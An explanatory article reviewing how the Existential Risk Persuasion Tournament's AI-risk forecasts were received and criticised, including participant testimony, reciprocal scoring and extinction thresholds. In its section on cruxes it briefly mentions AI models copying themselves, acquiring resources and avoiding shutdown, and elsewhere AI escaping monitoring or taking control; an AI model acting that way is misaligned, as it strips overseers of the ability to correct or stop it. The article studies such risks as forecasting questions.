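# Reception and criticism of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's findings on AI risk

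## What did the tournament find about AI risk, and why did it trouble Scott Alexander?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, ran the contest from June to October 2022 and released the results in July 2023. FRI asked 169 people how likely it was that AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers would kill a large share of humanity, or almost all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Generalists with good forecasting records gave much lower estimates than specialists did, especially about AI. Neither group changed its estimates much after months of paid debate.

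The tournament's estimates of AI risk were awkward for anyone who thought the danger was large, including Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In his July 2023 essay "The Extinction Tournament", he asked how far someone who has thought hard about AI should defer to a panel that disagrees.

### How the tournament worked

About half of the participants were superforecasters, generalists who earned the label through accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. The other half were experts on one of the risks or on threats to humanity in general. One group had 80 members and the other 89, but published summaries differ on which was larger. When FRI reports what "domain experts" thought about AI, it means only the AI specialists.

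The contest came from the team of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters well known. A recruitment notice from spring 2022, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

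The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts could talk to each other. In the last stage, participants could read what other teams had written and revise their forecasts once more. They communicated in writing, in comment threads, and often knew each other only by username.

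The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid participants for accuracy and persuasion. It could easily score forecasts that resolved in 2024 but could not score those for 2100, so for distant dates it paid people for predicting one another's answers instead. It also gave bonuses to participants who both wrote convincing explanations and predicted the rest of the field well, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). If each side knew something the other did not, these incentives gave both a reason to share it and to listen.

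### The estimates

FRI defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction as AI reducing the human population to below 5,000. The figures here are each group's median answers.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
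| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The AI experts' median extinction forecast was 3% in the figures FRI published, though some commentators give it as 3.9%. The published median is about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The experts' forecast for AI catastrophe was between five and six times the superforecasters'. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe by 2030 was unlikely, with medians of 0.01% for the superforecasters and 0.35% for the experts.

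The superforecasters were not dismissing AI in particular, since they gave it a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction, against 0.074% for nuclear war. They did give a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, nearly twice that of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high probabilities for AI risk tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Part of the gap between the two groups therefore seems to come from how likely they think disasters are in general, which no fact about neural networks would change. However, the groups disagreed much more about AI than about nuclear war.

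*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. One participant recalled changing several forecasts during discussion within the team, but seeing little movement after the teams exchanged write-ups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project that brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together to discuss AI alone. Again, neither camp moved substantially towards the other.

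Karger and colleagues think the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when they are less likely to face an embarrassing score. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate is the stronger evidence, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive with much more powerful machines would also give ordinary numbers for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Neither observation explains why the superforecasters did not change their views.

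### A small probability and a large budget

Low estimates of AI risk did not lead participants to give it low priority. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked them how they would split an extra $10,000 among the risks, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would divide $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, except that after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when dividing the $50 billion.

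The exception is consistent with the other answers, because the first two questions concern additions to what the world already spends, while the $50 billion is allocated as if nothing had been spent yet. Superforecasters could believe both that nuclear weapons deserve more money in total and that AI's current funding falls further short of what it deserves.

It is also reasonable to favour spending on a risk of 0.38%. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of losing nearly all of them is an expected loss of about 30 million lives. A sceptic who took part in both the tournament and FRI's follow-up wrote that a forecast around 0.5% "is not a statement that AI is safe" and that every sceptic in the follow-up saw cause for concern. The dispute over the medians therefore has little bearing on whether to fund more AI safety research. It matters much more for expensive measures such as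 halting AI development, where 0.38% and 33% could lead to opposite decisions.

### Alexander's dilemma

Alexander put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. He read the tournament as putting it between 0.3% and 5%, and even the more worried of the two groups gave an estimate about a tenth of his.

The archive page *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* dates Alexander's essay to 20 July 2023. The essay's opening, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) reproduces, describes the plan as he understood it. Experts would supply the knowledge, superforecasters would supply the skill at prediction, and together they ought to "converge on good predictions". The two groups did not converge, but their disagreement was a side issue for Alexander because both groups disagreed with his own estimate of AI risk, which was 33%.

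Alexander accepted that outsiders may sometimes reject expert opinion. His usual reasons for doing so were that experts can have incentives to say something other than what they believe, and that they can know their subject but be poor at statistics and prediction. The XPT weakened both reasons, because FRI paid for accuracy and half of the panel had a record of predicting well. "All of my usual arguments have been stripped away," he wrote, adding that the study might have been "deliberately designed to make me sweat".

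Alexander compared his position to that of an airline passenger who offers to take over from the pilot. The passenger may feel sure of himself, but that shouldn't matter to anyone else on board. People who deny the moon landings feel sure too, and Alexander wondered how he would differ from them if he dismissed a well-run panel because his own reasoning still seemed good to him.

Forecasters distinguish the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases, from the inside view, which judges it by its own details. The outside view gave Alexander reason to move a long way towards the panel's estimate, because people whose private reasoning clashes with the best panel available are usually wrong. But when he considered the details himself, the arguments for AI risk looked as strong as before, even though he knew the panel's number. He described the inside-view theory of changing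 one's mind, half in jest, as asking a "mysterious lobe of your brain" what it thinks. On that theory, nobody could force him to revise his estimate, and he would still believe 33% if that was the answer he got after taking in the tournament's results.

Alexander held back partly because, he argued, many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, possibly including some of the AI experts, if they worked on something like robot arms. He thought even a clever person would need more than a couple of months of discussion, shared with many other questions, to absorb the subject. He had also long since considered and rejected the arguments he heard from the sceptics.

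Whether the participants were well informed is a factual question, and some of them have since given evidence on it. The complaint about bad arguments is a weaker defence because it relies on the inside view again, like a passenger who finds the pilot's explanations unconvincing. One reader replied that he found the arguments for doom just as unconvincing, and that the participants had probably understood the idea well and found it implausible.

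Alexander's compromise was to act on the outside view, as a good citizen would, while keeping the inside-view estimate intact beside it. He wanted to prevent double counting. Suppose twenty people have each worked through the question and would say 30%, but each reports 5% out of respect for a panel that said 1%. Someone who later surveys them takes the twenty low numbers for independent support and lowers another estimate. The panel's judgement has then been counted many times, and the twenty people's own reasoning is hidden.

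That is a good argument for telling people which kind of number you are giving, but it settles less about which number to act on. A person who believes 33% but acts on 3% will sometimes do what looks to him like a serious mistake. The surveys on spending make this a slightly smaller problem, since someone deciding where to give the next $10,000 would choose AI with either number.

### What readers made of it

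Many readers objected to the comparison with the pilot. One noted that airlines complete 30 to 40 million flights a year and only a few go wrong. A pilot who misjudges a landing also finds out at once, while nobody has ever forecast human extinction and learned the result. Another reader suggested a better comparison would be a professional stock-picker, who knows far more about the market than his audience does but whose picks do no better than chance. On this view, an outsider should ask how much the experts know, how hard the task is, and how well they have done it before.

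The panel does poorly on the last two questions. Superforecasters have a track record, but on short-run questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first XPT questions to resolve and their views of long-run risk. The reply therefore seriously weakens the case for deferring to the panel, but it doesn't support Alexander's 33%. He had no track record on this kind of question either, so a reader who trusts the panel less on these grounds has no reason to trust him more.

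One commenter suggested that, instead of revising their estimates or their opinion of the experts, people could class the question as unpredictable and decline to give a number. In the recruitment notice, Tetlock had already described the tournament as a test of human judgement in areas that some sceptics regard as "inherently indeterminate". Declining may be the honest answer to a survey, but it is less useful to a government or a donor, because any decision about how much to spend on AI safety implies a judgement about the size of the risk.

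A reader also objected that 33% can't be compared with 0.3–5% without error bars, because wide enough bars might make the estimates compatible. FRI did publish confidence intervals, and for total extinction risk they look narrow, with upper bounds only two to five times the lower ones. But a commenter on FRI's announcement pointed out that those intervals show how precisely FRI had estimated each group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was. If most people round to the same few numbers, the interval around the median can be narrow even when every forecaster is very unsure.

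This mostly fails to make the two views compatible, because a probability for a single event already includes the forecaster's doubt. If someone gives weight *w* to the possibility that Alexander is right about the 33%, and otherwise thinks the risk is zero, their overall estimate is 0.33 × *w*. For that estimate to match the median superforecaster's 0.38%, *w* can be no more than about 1.2%. For it to match the experts' 3%, *w* can be no more than about 9%. If the other views also put the risk above zero, *w* has to be even smaller. The median superforecaster, if consistent, was therefore almost certain that Alexander was wrong, even if the reasons may have felt vague.

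The median does not show how much individual forecasts varied. One participant reported putting the chance of human extinction from AI at 22% during the tournament, and would have put it in the thirties by the time the results came out. The participant said the published results hardly affected this estimate.

Other readers did change their estimates, and in more than one direction. One with moderate knowledge of AI had thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can do) possible but unlikely. This reader reported an order-of-magnitude change in the estimated chance of something very bad coming from AI because of the experts' median probability of AGI by 2100, which was 87%. The reader mistook that figure for the share of experts who expected AGI, so the change was evidently upwards, although the same results had pushed Alexander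 towards a lower estimate. One commenter thought Alexander's adjustment was about the right size, and another thought it should have been much bigger.

Perhaps the most useful suggestion came from a commenter who proposed starting from the outside view and then asking, point by point, how AI differs from the cases where deference works, instead of treating the two views as rival authorities. For instance, expert opinion on the moon landings is stable, whereas AI experts had been predictably raising their estimates for a decade. If that is so, a person can reasonably move to a higher estimate before the experts do. Others can also check each claimed difference. Alexander later took a similar approach in *My AI Opinions*, where he keeps some probability on advanced AI arriving very late, past 2045, partly "to leave space for the Outside View argument". The views of people who disagree with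 him are thus one of several considerations in his own estimate.

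## Were the participants the right people, and did they try hard enough?

Scott Alexander kept his own estimate partly because he suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI. Several participants have since described their experience. One of the fullest accounts is *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a critical post published on the forum LessWrong in 2023 by Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster.

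### What participants saw

McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI seemed to have chosen experts who had a respectable publication on one of the risks. He expected them to beat random guesses, though "maybe not by a large margin", and doubted that FRI had the money or prestige to attract the very best people. Because FRI divided the 169 participants into teams, he met only a small fraction of them, so his account is good evidence about a few teams but weak evidence about the participants as a whole.

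He also thought the tournament covered too many questions at once. There were 59, and the organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 and to look at more if they could. McCluskey would have dropped most of them and debated when AGI that wasn't aligned with human aims would become dangerous, and how suddenly AGI would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought participants had got most of the benefit of discussion after a couple of weeks.

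Many of McCluskey's fellow superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. AI's progress since 2022 has made that view hard to defend, but McCluskey could see why they held it, since anyone who followed AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of overpromising, with success always about 30 years away. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he had no arguments ready for doubters, and he never got them to look closely. His main success was with a colleague who could not see how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical work on causation, and the colleague came to think the problem might be solvable. The colleague, who has since come forward, remains a sceptic.

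Other participants complained more about effort than expertise. One, who believed FRI had counted them as a superforecaster, wrote "I'm really not". They said that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and that one teammate thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent, and recalled a forecaster who put the number of future humans below 100. A software engineer with no forecasting experience applied after reading about the tournament on Alexander's blog, and guessed that FRI had classed them as an expert. The engineer spent hours on research at first, then procrastinated and took little part in the debate.

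Both people were guessing how FRI had classified them, so their stories do not establish that it mislabelled anyone. Even if it did, a few careless answers would hardly affect the superforecasters' published figure for AI extinction. That figure is a median, which depends on the answers in the middle, and by McCluskey's count 88 superforecasters answered the question. Poor discussion could matter more, because it might have kept the people who gave those middle answers from changing their minds.

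In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant explained why they had lost motivation. One forecast about pandemics had taken them about 90 minutes. Feedback from teammates often took more than a week, and by then the participant had forgotten their reasoning and had to rely on notes. They never felt a connection with any of the dozen people on the team.

Some participants described better experiences. One said most of the best discussions came in the later stages. Another recalled several teammates who wrote detailed, well-supported explanations, but said the team's long discussions of AI changed no one's mind. An expert who replied to McCluskey's post remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions, though the overall change was small.

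These accounts can all be true, since the teams differed. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) asked Karger, FRI's research director, about the complaints about effort. Karger, who had read the discussions as they happened, said some were of very high quality and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He could not say how common each was, but he had seen good work from every group. He also said the XPT got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks, and that critics can always say participants should have spent longer. That is a fair comparison with other surveys, but it doesn't show that the participants spent long enough.

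Ignorance of machine learning wasn't limited to sceptics, and not all of them shared it. One superforecaster who defended the low estimates had a PhD in the subject and argued that killing nearly everyone is physically very hard, that societies take decades to adopt new technology, and that rival AI systems would get in one another's way. Another participant agreed with McCluskey that the debate was shallow, but said most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with its better critics. Better-informed participants might therefore have given different estimates, but the testimony doesn't show whether those estimates would have been higher or lower.

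### How FRI chose its experts, and who stayed

FRI contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts judged their expertise from publications and work history, and a third person helped to settle disagreements. They selected 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk, 9 on climate, and 15 who studied long-run risks in general. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. By McCluskey's figures, only 27 AI experts answered the question on AI extinction. With so few people, replacing a handful could have noticeably changed the experts' median.

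Critics suspect that the recruits tended to be worried about AI before the tournament began. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. If people joined the expert group because they already believed this, they raised the experts' estimates and widened the gap between the two groups. But the same figures would appear if people had studied AI risk, concluded that it was serious, and then gone to meet others who agreed. In that case, the superforecasters' estimates might be lower because they knew less. FRI's survey gives some support to this reading, since 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared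 with 11% of the superforecasters.

The nuclear forecasts offer a rough check on whether the experts were just repeating the effective altruism movement's usual numbers. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* is influential in the movement, puts the existential risk from nuclear war over about a century at 0.1%. As a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out, the tournament's nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure. These experts were evidently not just repeating the movement's numbers. But there were only 12 of them, and the meetup figure covers experts of every kind, so the AI specialists may have had much closer ties to the movement.

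About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter argued that joining a long forecasting tournament is normal for superforecasters but unusual for academics, so the experts who joined and stayed were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. That would also raise the experts' estimates and widen the gap. This explanation is plausible but untested. The commenter suggested testing it by measuring participants' personalities and by running the same tournament with academics who work on unrelated subjects.

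But dropout could also have narrowed the gap. If the dropout rates applied evenly, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts remained by the end. McCluskey thought this imbalance probably created mild peer pressure against the experts' position, and that superforecasters were more persuasive because they were better at turning general knowledge into probabilities.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that dropout was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds but not for the final estimates. The response counts support the second point. Of the 80 experts, 71 answered the question on AI extinction, far more than stayed to the end, so the published figures apparently include forecasts from people who later left.

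He conceded more about recruitment, calling it "somewhat ad hoc" and the result a convenience sample of people who were available and willing. The participants were closer to effective altruism, and perhaps younger, than most people would expect of a panel of experts. He would have preferred to start from a defined population, as Katja Grace's surveys at the research group AI Impacts do by contacting people who have published computer science papers. Readers of those surveys know whom the researchers asked, although the people who answered may not be representative, since the response rate in 2022 was only 17%.

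The Unjournal (2024), which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of FRI's report that summer. In a later comment, it described using an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare the report with the 2025 journal version. According to this comparison, some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but FRI had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the model or the evaluators might be wrong.

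Karger said the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points but shrank less as a ratio, from twelve times to about eight. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters moved slightly further away from them. The change is statistically significant by the usual standard if every forecast counts as independent, but the participants had spent months reading one another's comments and the same news, so Karger put little weight on it.

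### Would more effort have produced agreement?

If lack of effort was the main obstacle, the participants who worked hardest should have changed their minds most. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few minds changed "even among the most active participants". That counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people with firm opinions may also argue most.

FRI tested the idea more directly in a follow-up project, which it ran in April and May 2023 and published in 2024. For about eight weeks, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it discussed only that subject. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given very low estimates in the XPT. To find the concerned group, FRI asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and other effective altruists to recommend people who could argue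 the case thoughtfully. FRI hoped this would partly answer the complaint that the XPT's experts had represented their side badly.

The participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and met on structured video calls, some with outside experts. This dealt with several complaints about the XPT's written format and long list of questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 30.

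At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. A gap of roughly 20 percentage points remained at the end. Karger thought participants on each side had largely come to understand the other's arguments, and saw no evidence that spending 1,000 hours rather than 50 to 100 would have closed the gap.

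The result makes it much less likely that the two sides disagreed only because they had never properly listened to each other's arguments. But FRI chose its sceptics for their low estimates, which they had already kept through months of argument in the XPT. The concerned group began at about eight times the XPT experts' median. People at the extremes may be the hardest to move, so the project is weak evidence on whether a typical superforecaster and a typical AI expert would agree after 80 hours together. Another weakness is that the concerned group did much less of the work, even though its estimates had more room to fall.

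### Why so few people changed their minds

FRI also used the follow-up to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. It gave participants dozens of questions that would resolve by 2030 and asked how each answer would affect their estimate of AI risk. Participants' own estimates implied that the best single question would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

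That figure partly reflects what the sceptics thought would happen. One question, described by Rodriguez and Harris, was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only about a 1% chance. Weighted by that chance, the increase is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A question can therefore score badly as a crux even if a surprising answer would change people's minds a great deal. The method also considered questions one at a time. Karger acknowledged that several surprises together might have a larger effect, and that people might be wrong about how they would react.

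The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction and cases where misuse or misalignment of AI at least halved the population and greatly reduced human wellbeing. The concerned group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Karger concluded that much of the dispute is about timing. That seems partly right, but the 1,000-year question changed the outcome as well as the date, so some of the agreement may come from counting disasters that many people survive.

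McCluskey's former colleague, who also took part in the follow-up, offered another explanation. The colleague listed twelve steps between today's AI and human extinction, including the invention of superhuman AI, cheap robotics, political acceptance, and a failure of monitoring. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, given the ones before it, arrives at 0.9¹², or about 28%. Someone who gives each step 70% arrives at 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. Moderate disagreement on every step can therefore produce estimates twenty times apart. Persuading the second person that one of the steps is certain would raise their estimate only to about 2%.

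The weakness of this reasoning is that multiplying probabilities over a long chain of steps can produce a small number almost automatically. Another participant suspected that people don't picture each step clearly and drift towards middling probabilities. The colleague admitted that some of the steps might not be necessary, and removing any of them raises the result. Even so, the arithmetic explains how well-informed people could talk for weeks and concede points, yet barely change their estimates.

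Participants in the XPT also suggested more ordinary causes for the lack of agreement. Superforecasters and experts began to exchange views only after months of work, when many people were tired and posting in the forum was optional. One participant wondered whether the separate teams had encouraged tribal stubbornness. The follow-up removed some of these obstacles and still produced little agreement, so they were probably not the main cause. Karger thought the evidence favoured explanations based on different long-run expectations and broader disagreements about how fragile the world is and how well governments and societies respond to danger.

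In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues put more emphasis on people's motivation to confirm what they already believe. The 12-step calculation shows that a stalemate can also arise without bias. The sceptics' answer about self-copying AI also doesn't fit the motivational explanation easily, because they named in advance a finding that would lead them to raise their estimate tenfold. However, they risked little by naming it, since they were almost certain it would never occur.

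## Could the questions and rewards draw out sound estimates of extinction?

Critics argued that FRI's rewards gave participants a reason to misstate their beliefs, and that its questions left out much of what people fear from AI. Either flaw could have made the estimates misleading, even if participants were well informed and worked hard. Some critics also said that the way FRI presented the questions had pushed the answers up or down.

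### Paying for forecasts of extinction

Forecasting contests often base rewards on squared error. Suppose a forecaster can earn up to $100 and gives extinction a probability of *p*. The forecaster loses 100 × *p*² dollars if humanity survives and 100 × (1 − *p*)² dollars if it dies out. Someone who believes the risk is 20% expects to earn the most by answering 20%. That answer pays $96 if humanity survives and $36 if it doesn't, which averages $84 at a 20% risk. Answering zero would average $80.

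But nobody can collect the $36, because forecasters are paid only if humanity survives. Without it, the honest answer is worth 0.8 × $96, or $76.80, while an answer of zero is still worth 0.8 × $100, or $80. For the same reason, zero is the most profitable answer even for someone who is 99% sure of extinction.

FRI's solution, called reciprocal scoring, is to pay forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Organisers can check those predictions as soon as everyone has answered. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Alexander explained in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 post on his blog, that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to settle on.

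For dates after 2030, XPT participants gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Their reciprocal score depended on how accurate those predictions were.

Some research supported the method. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three people who win a prize only if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Either outcome is stable, because anyone who gives a different estimate loses the prize. The three will choose the careful estimate if they all know that at least one of them will do the work, the prize justifies the effort, and they all expect careful research to lead to the same answer. The last condition is doubtful for AI risk, because the two groups' estimates were still far apart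 after months of work.

The same paper reports an experiment from June 2021 in which 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group could win prizes for coming close to the real outcomes, and another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). A third group knew that accuracy would not affect its pay. On the main measure, where lower scores are better, the first two groups had medians of −0.53 and −0.52, against −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which took account of the full range each person gave, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against real outcomes. These results are good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but the forecasts covered familiar subjects over less than four weeks.

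In a second study, two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their pooled forecast of total deaths, made in August 2020, was far too low. They expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the count reached almost 379,000. They expected about 110,000 in 2021, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September.

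The tournament's designers knew this. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for tournaments like the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call measures based on other people's opinions a "silver standard" and warn that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

### Was it a beauty contest?

One critic called the incentives for predicting an apocalypse "necessarily screwy" and thought a Keynesian contest didn't really fix them. The worry is that participants try to guess other people's opinions instead of working out what will happen.

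In the 2021 version of reciprocal scoring, a single number served both as a person's forecast and as their guess about the others, so the organisers might not learn what the person believed. Suppose someone believes the risk is 20% but expects the group's median to be 1%. With a $100 prize and squared error, answering 20% would cost them 100 × 0.19², or $3.61, while answering 1% would cost nothing. Someone who also cares about being right might compromise. In the 2021 paper's model, such a person reports a weighted average of the two numbers, which is 10.5% if they care equally about the prize and being right.

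Karger and colleagues replied that there is less reason to expect the other forecasters to be biased if they have strong records. They also argued that private information should matter less in large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reasoning works for facts, but less well for AI risk, where everyone may have read the same argument and most may have rejected it. In a survey after the Covid study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the average difference was only 15%.

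The XPT largely removed this problem by asking for the two numbers separately. The person in the example could honestly enter 20% as their own belief and 1% as their prediction of the group without lowering their score. However, the score rewarded only the prediction of the group, while the published medians for 2100 come from participants' own beliefs. Participants still had reasons to think about their own estimates, since they had to explain their forecasts to teammates and could win prizes for good explanations. But Alexander had felt pressure to defer to the panel partly because FRI paid it for accuracy, and FRI paid only indirectly for accuracy on the forecasts that troubled him most.

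There is little sign that participants treated zero as the safe answer. On the four extinction questions, between 3% and 6% of forecasts were exactly zero, and most of those came from superforecasters. Copying may have been more common. A biology expert admitted going along with everyone else on AI because they had little to contribute. FRI's figures for AI experts would not include that person's answer, but another participant recalled that some teammates had also deferred to group averages or published estimates.

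### Did the people who understood the others know more about AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were better at predicting other participants' answers, a skill it calls "intersubjective accuracy", gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this gave a median estimate of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

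If people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting events, these results suggest that even the superforecasters' median was too high. Some evidence links this skill, called intersubjective accuracy, to accuracy on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades.

Someone can also be good at predicting others' forecasts without knowing more about AI. Superforecasters outscored experts at this because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have done better because they knew their colleagues.

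That doesn't explain why low estimates went with high scores within each group, but people's tendency to assume that others think as they do might. It would fit the overestimates that Karger and colleagues found among the strongest believers in AI risk. Suppose two people each assume that the superforecasters share their view of AI extinction. One believes 0.088% and misses the true median of 0.38% by about 0.3 percentage points. The other believes 5% and misses by about 4.6 points, roughly 16 times as much. The second person would do slightly better at predicting the experts' 3%, but the first would have a much smaller total error across both predictions. If the score measures distance in percentage points, people with low estimates therefore score better, whether or not their estimates are right. This could account for much of the pattern, so the low estimates of the best predictors are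 weak evidence that the risk is low.

### What counted as extinction

A commenter on Morris's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023), a post about FRI's plans, calculated that reaching FRI's extinction threshold of 5,000 people means losing 99.99994% of humanity.

For some forecasters, the extinction threshold was almost enough to decide the question. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Another argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. On this reasoning, an AI could destroy every country without causing extinction as FRI defined it.

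The commenter on Morris's post guessed that many participants had been picturing the loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity. Even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people alive. If the guess is right, the published estimates are too high as answers to the question FRI asked, though they may be closer to what most readers mean by extinction. The commenter wanted FRI to ask about losses between the XPT's two thresholds, the death of 10% of humanity and the death of almost everyone.

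The strict threshold does little to explain why the two groups disagreed, since their estimates also differed widely for AI catastrophe, which required only 10% of people to die.

The deadline may have mattered more. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' figures were 6% and 7%. Extending the deadline by a century tripled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts', which fits the idea that the dispute is partly about how quickly disaster would follow. However, fewer than 25 AI experts answered, and the survey asked about extinction from any cause without defining it.

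Other readers objected that the tournament left out outcomes that could be as bad as extinction. One asked what the forecasters would have said about humanity permanently losing control of its future without dying out. Another wanted questions about dictators using AI to take over the world and about a lasting dystopia. This reader also argued that the date when humans lose control matters more than the date of any later catastrophe, because it would be too late to act once control was lost.

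A member of FRI's team who had not been there when the questions were set guessed that the team chose catastrophe and extinction because they were easier to define precisely. That is a reasonable ground, since a population count can settle whether extinction has happened, whereas people could argue for years about whether humanity had lost control.

But the choice makes the XPT's numbers hard to compare with others. Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120. A superforecaster could answer 0.38% to FRI's question and, without contradiction, give a much higher chance of permanent rule by machines. Similarly, the sceptics in the follow-up gave far higher estimates for a broader set of disasters over 1,000 years.

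### Did the format push the numbers up or down?

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. FRI then questioned people from the same sample again, this time showing them ten probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asking them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for AI extinction.

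Critics attribute the first of these, a 750,000-fold drop, to anchoring, in which a number people have already seen influences their later estimates. People may also associate percentages with ordinary events such as elections, and odds with lotteries. But FRI changed the format and supplied examples at the same time, so the survey can't separate their effects. One commenter suggested pairing percentages with the examples of tiny probabilities, and odds with more ordinary examples, such as rolling a five. Whatever the cause, the result shows that most of these graduates had no stable number in mind, but not which answer was closer to the truth.

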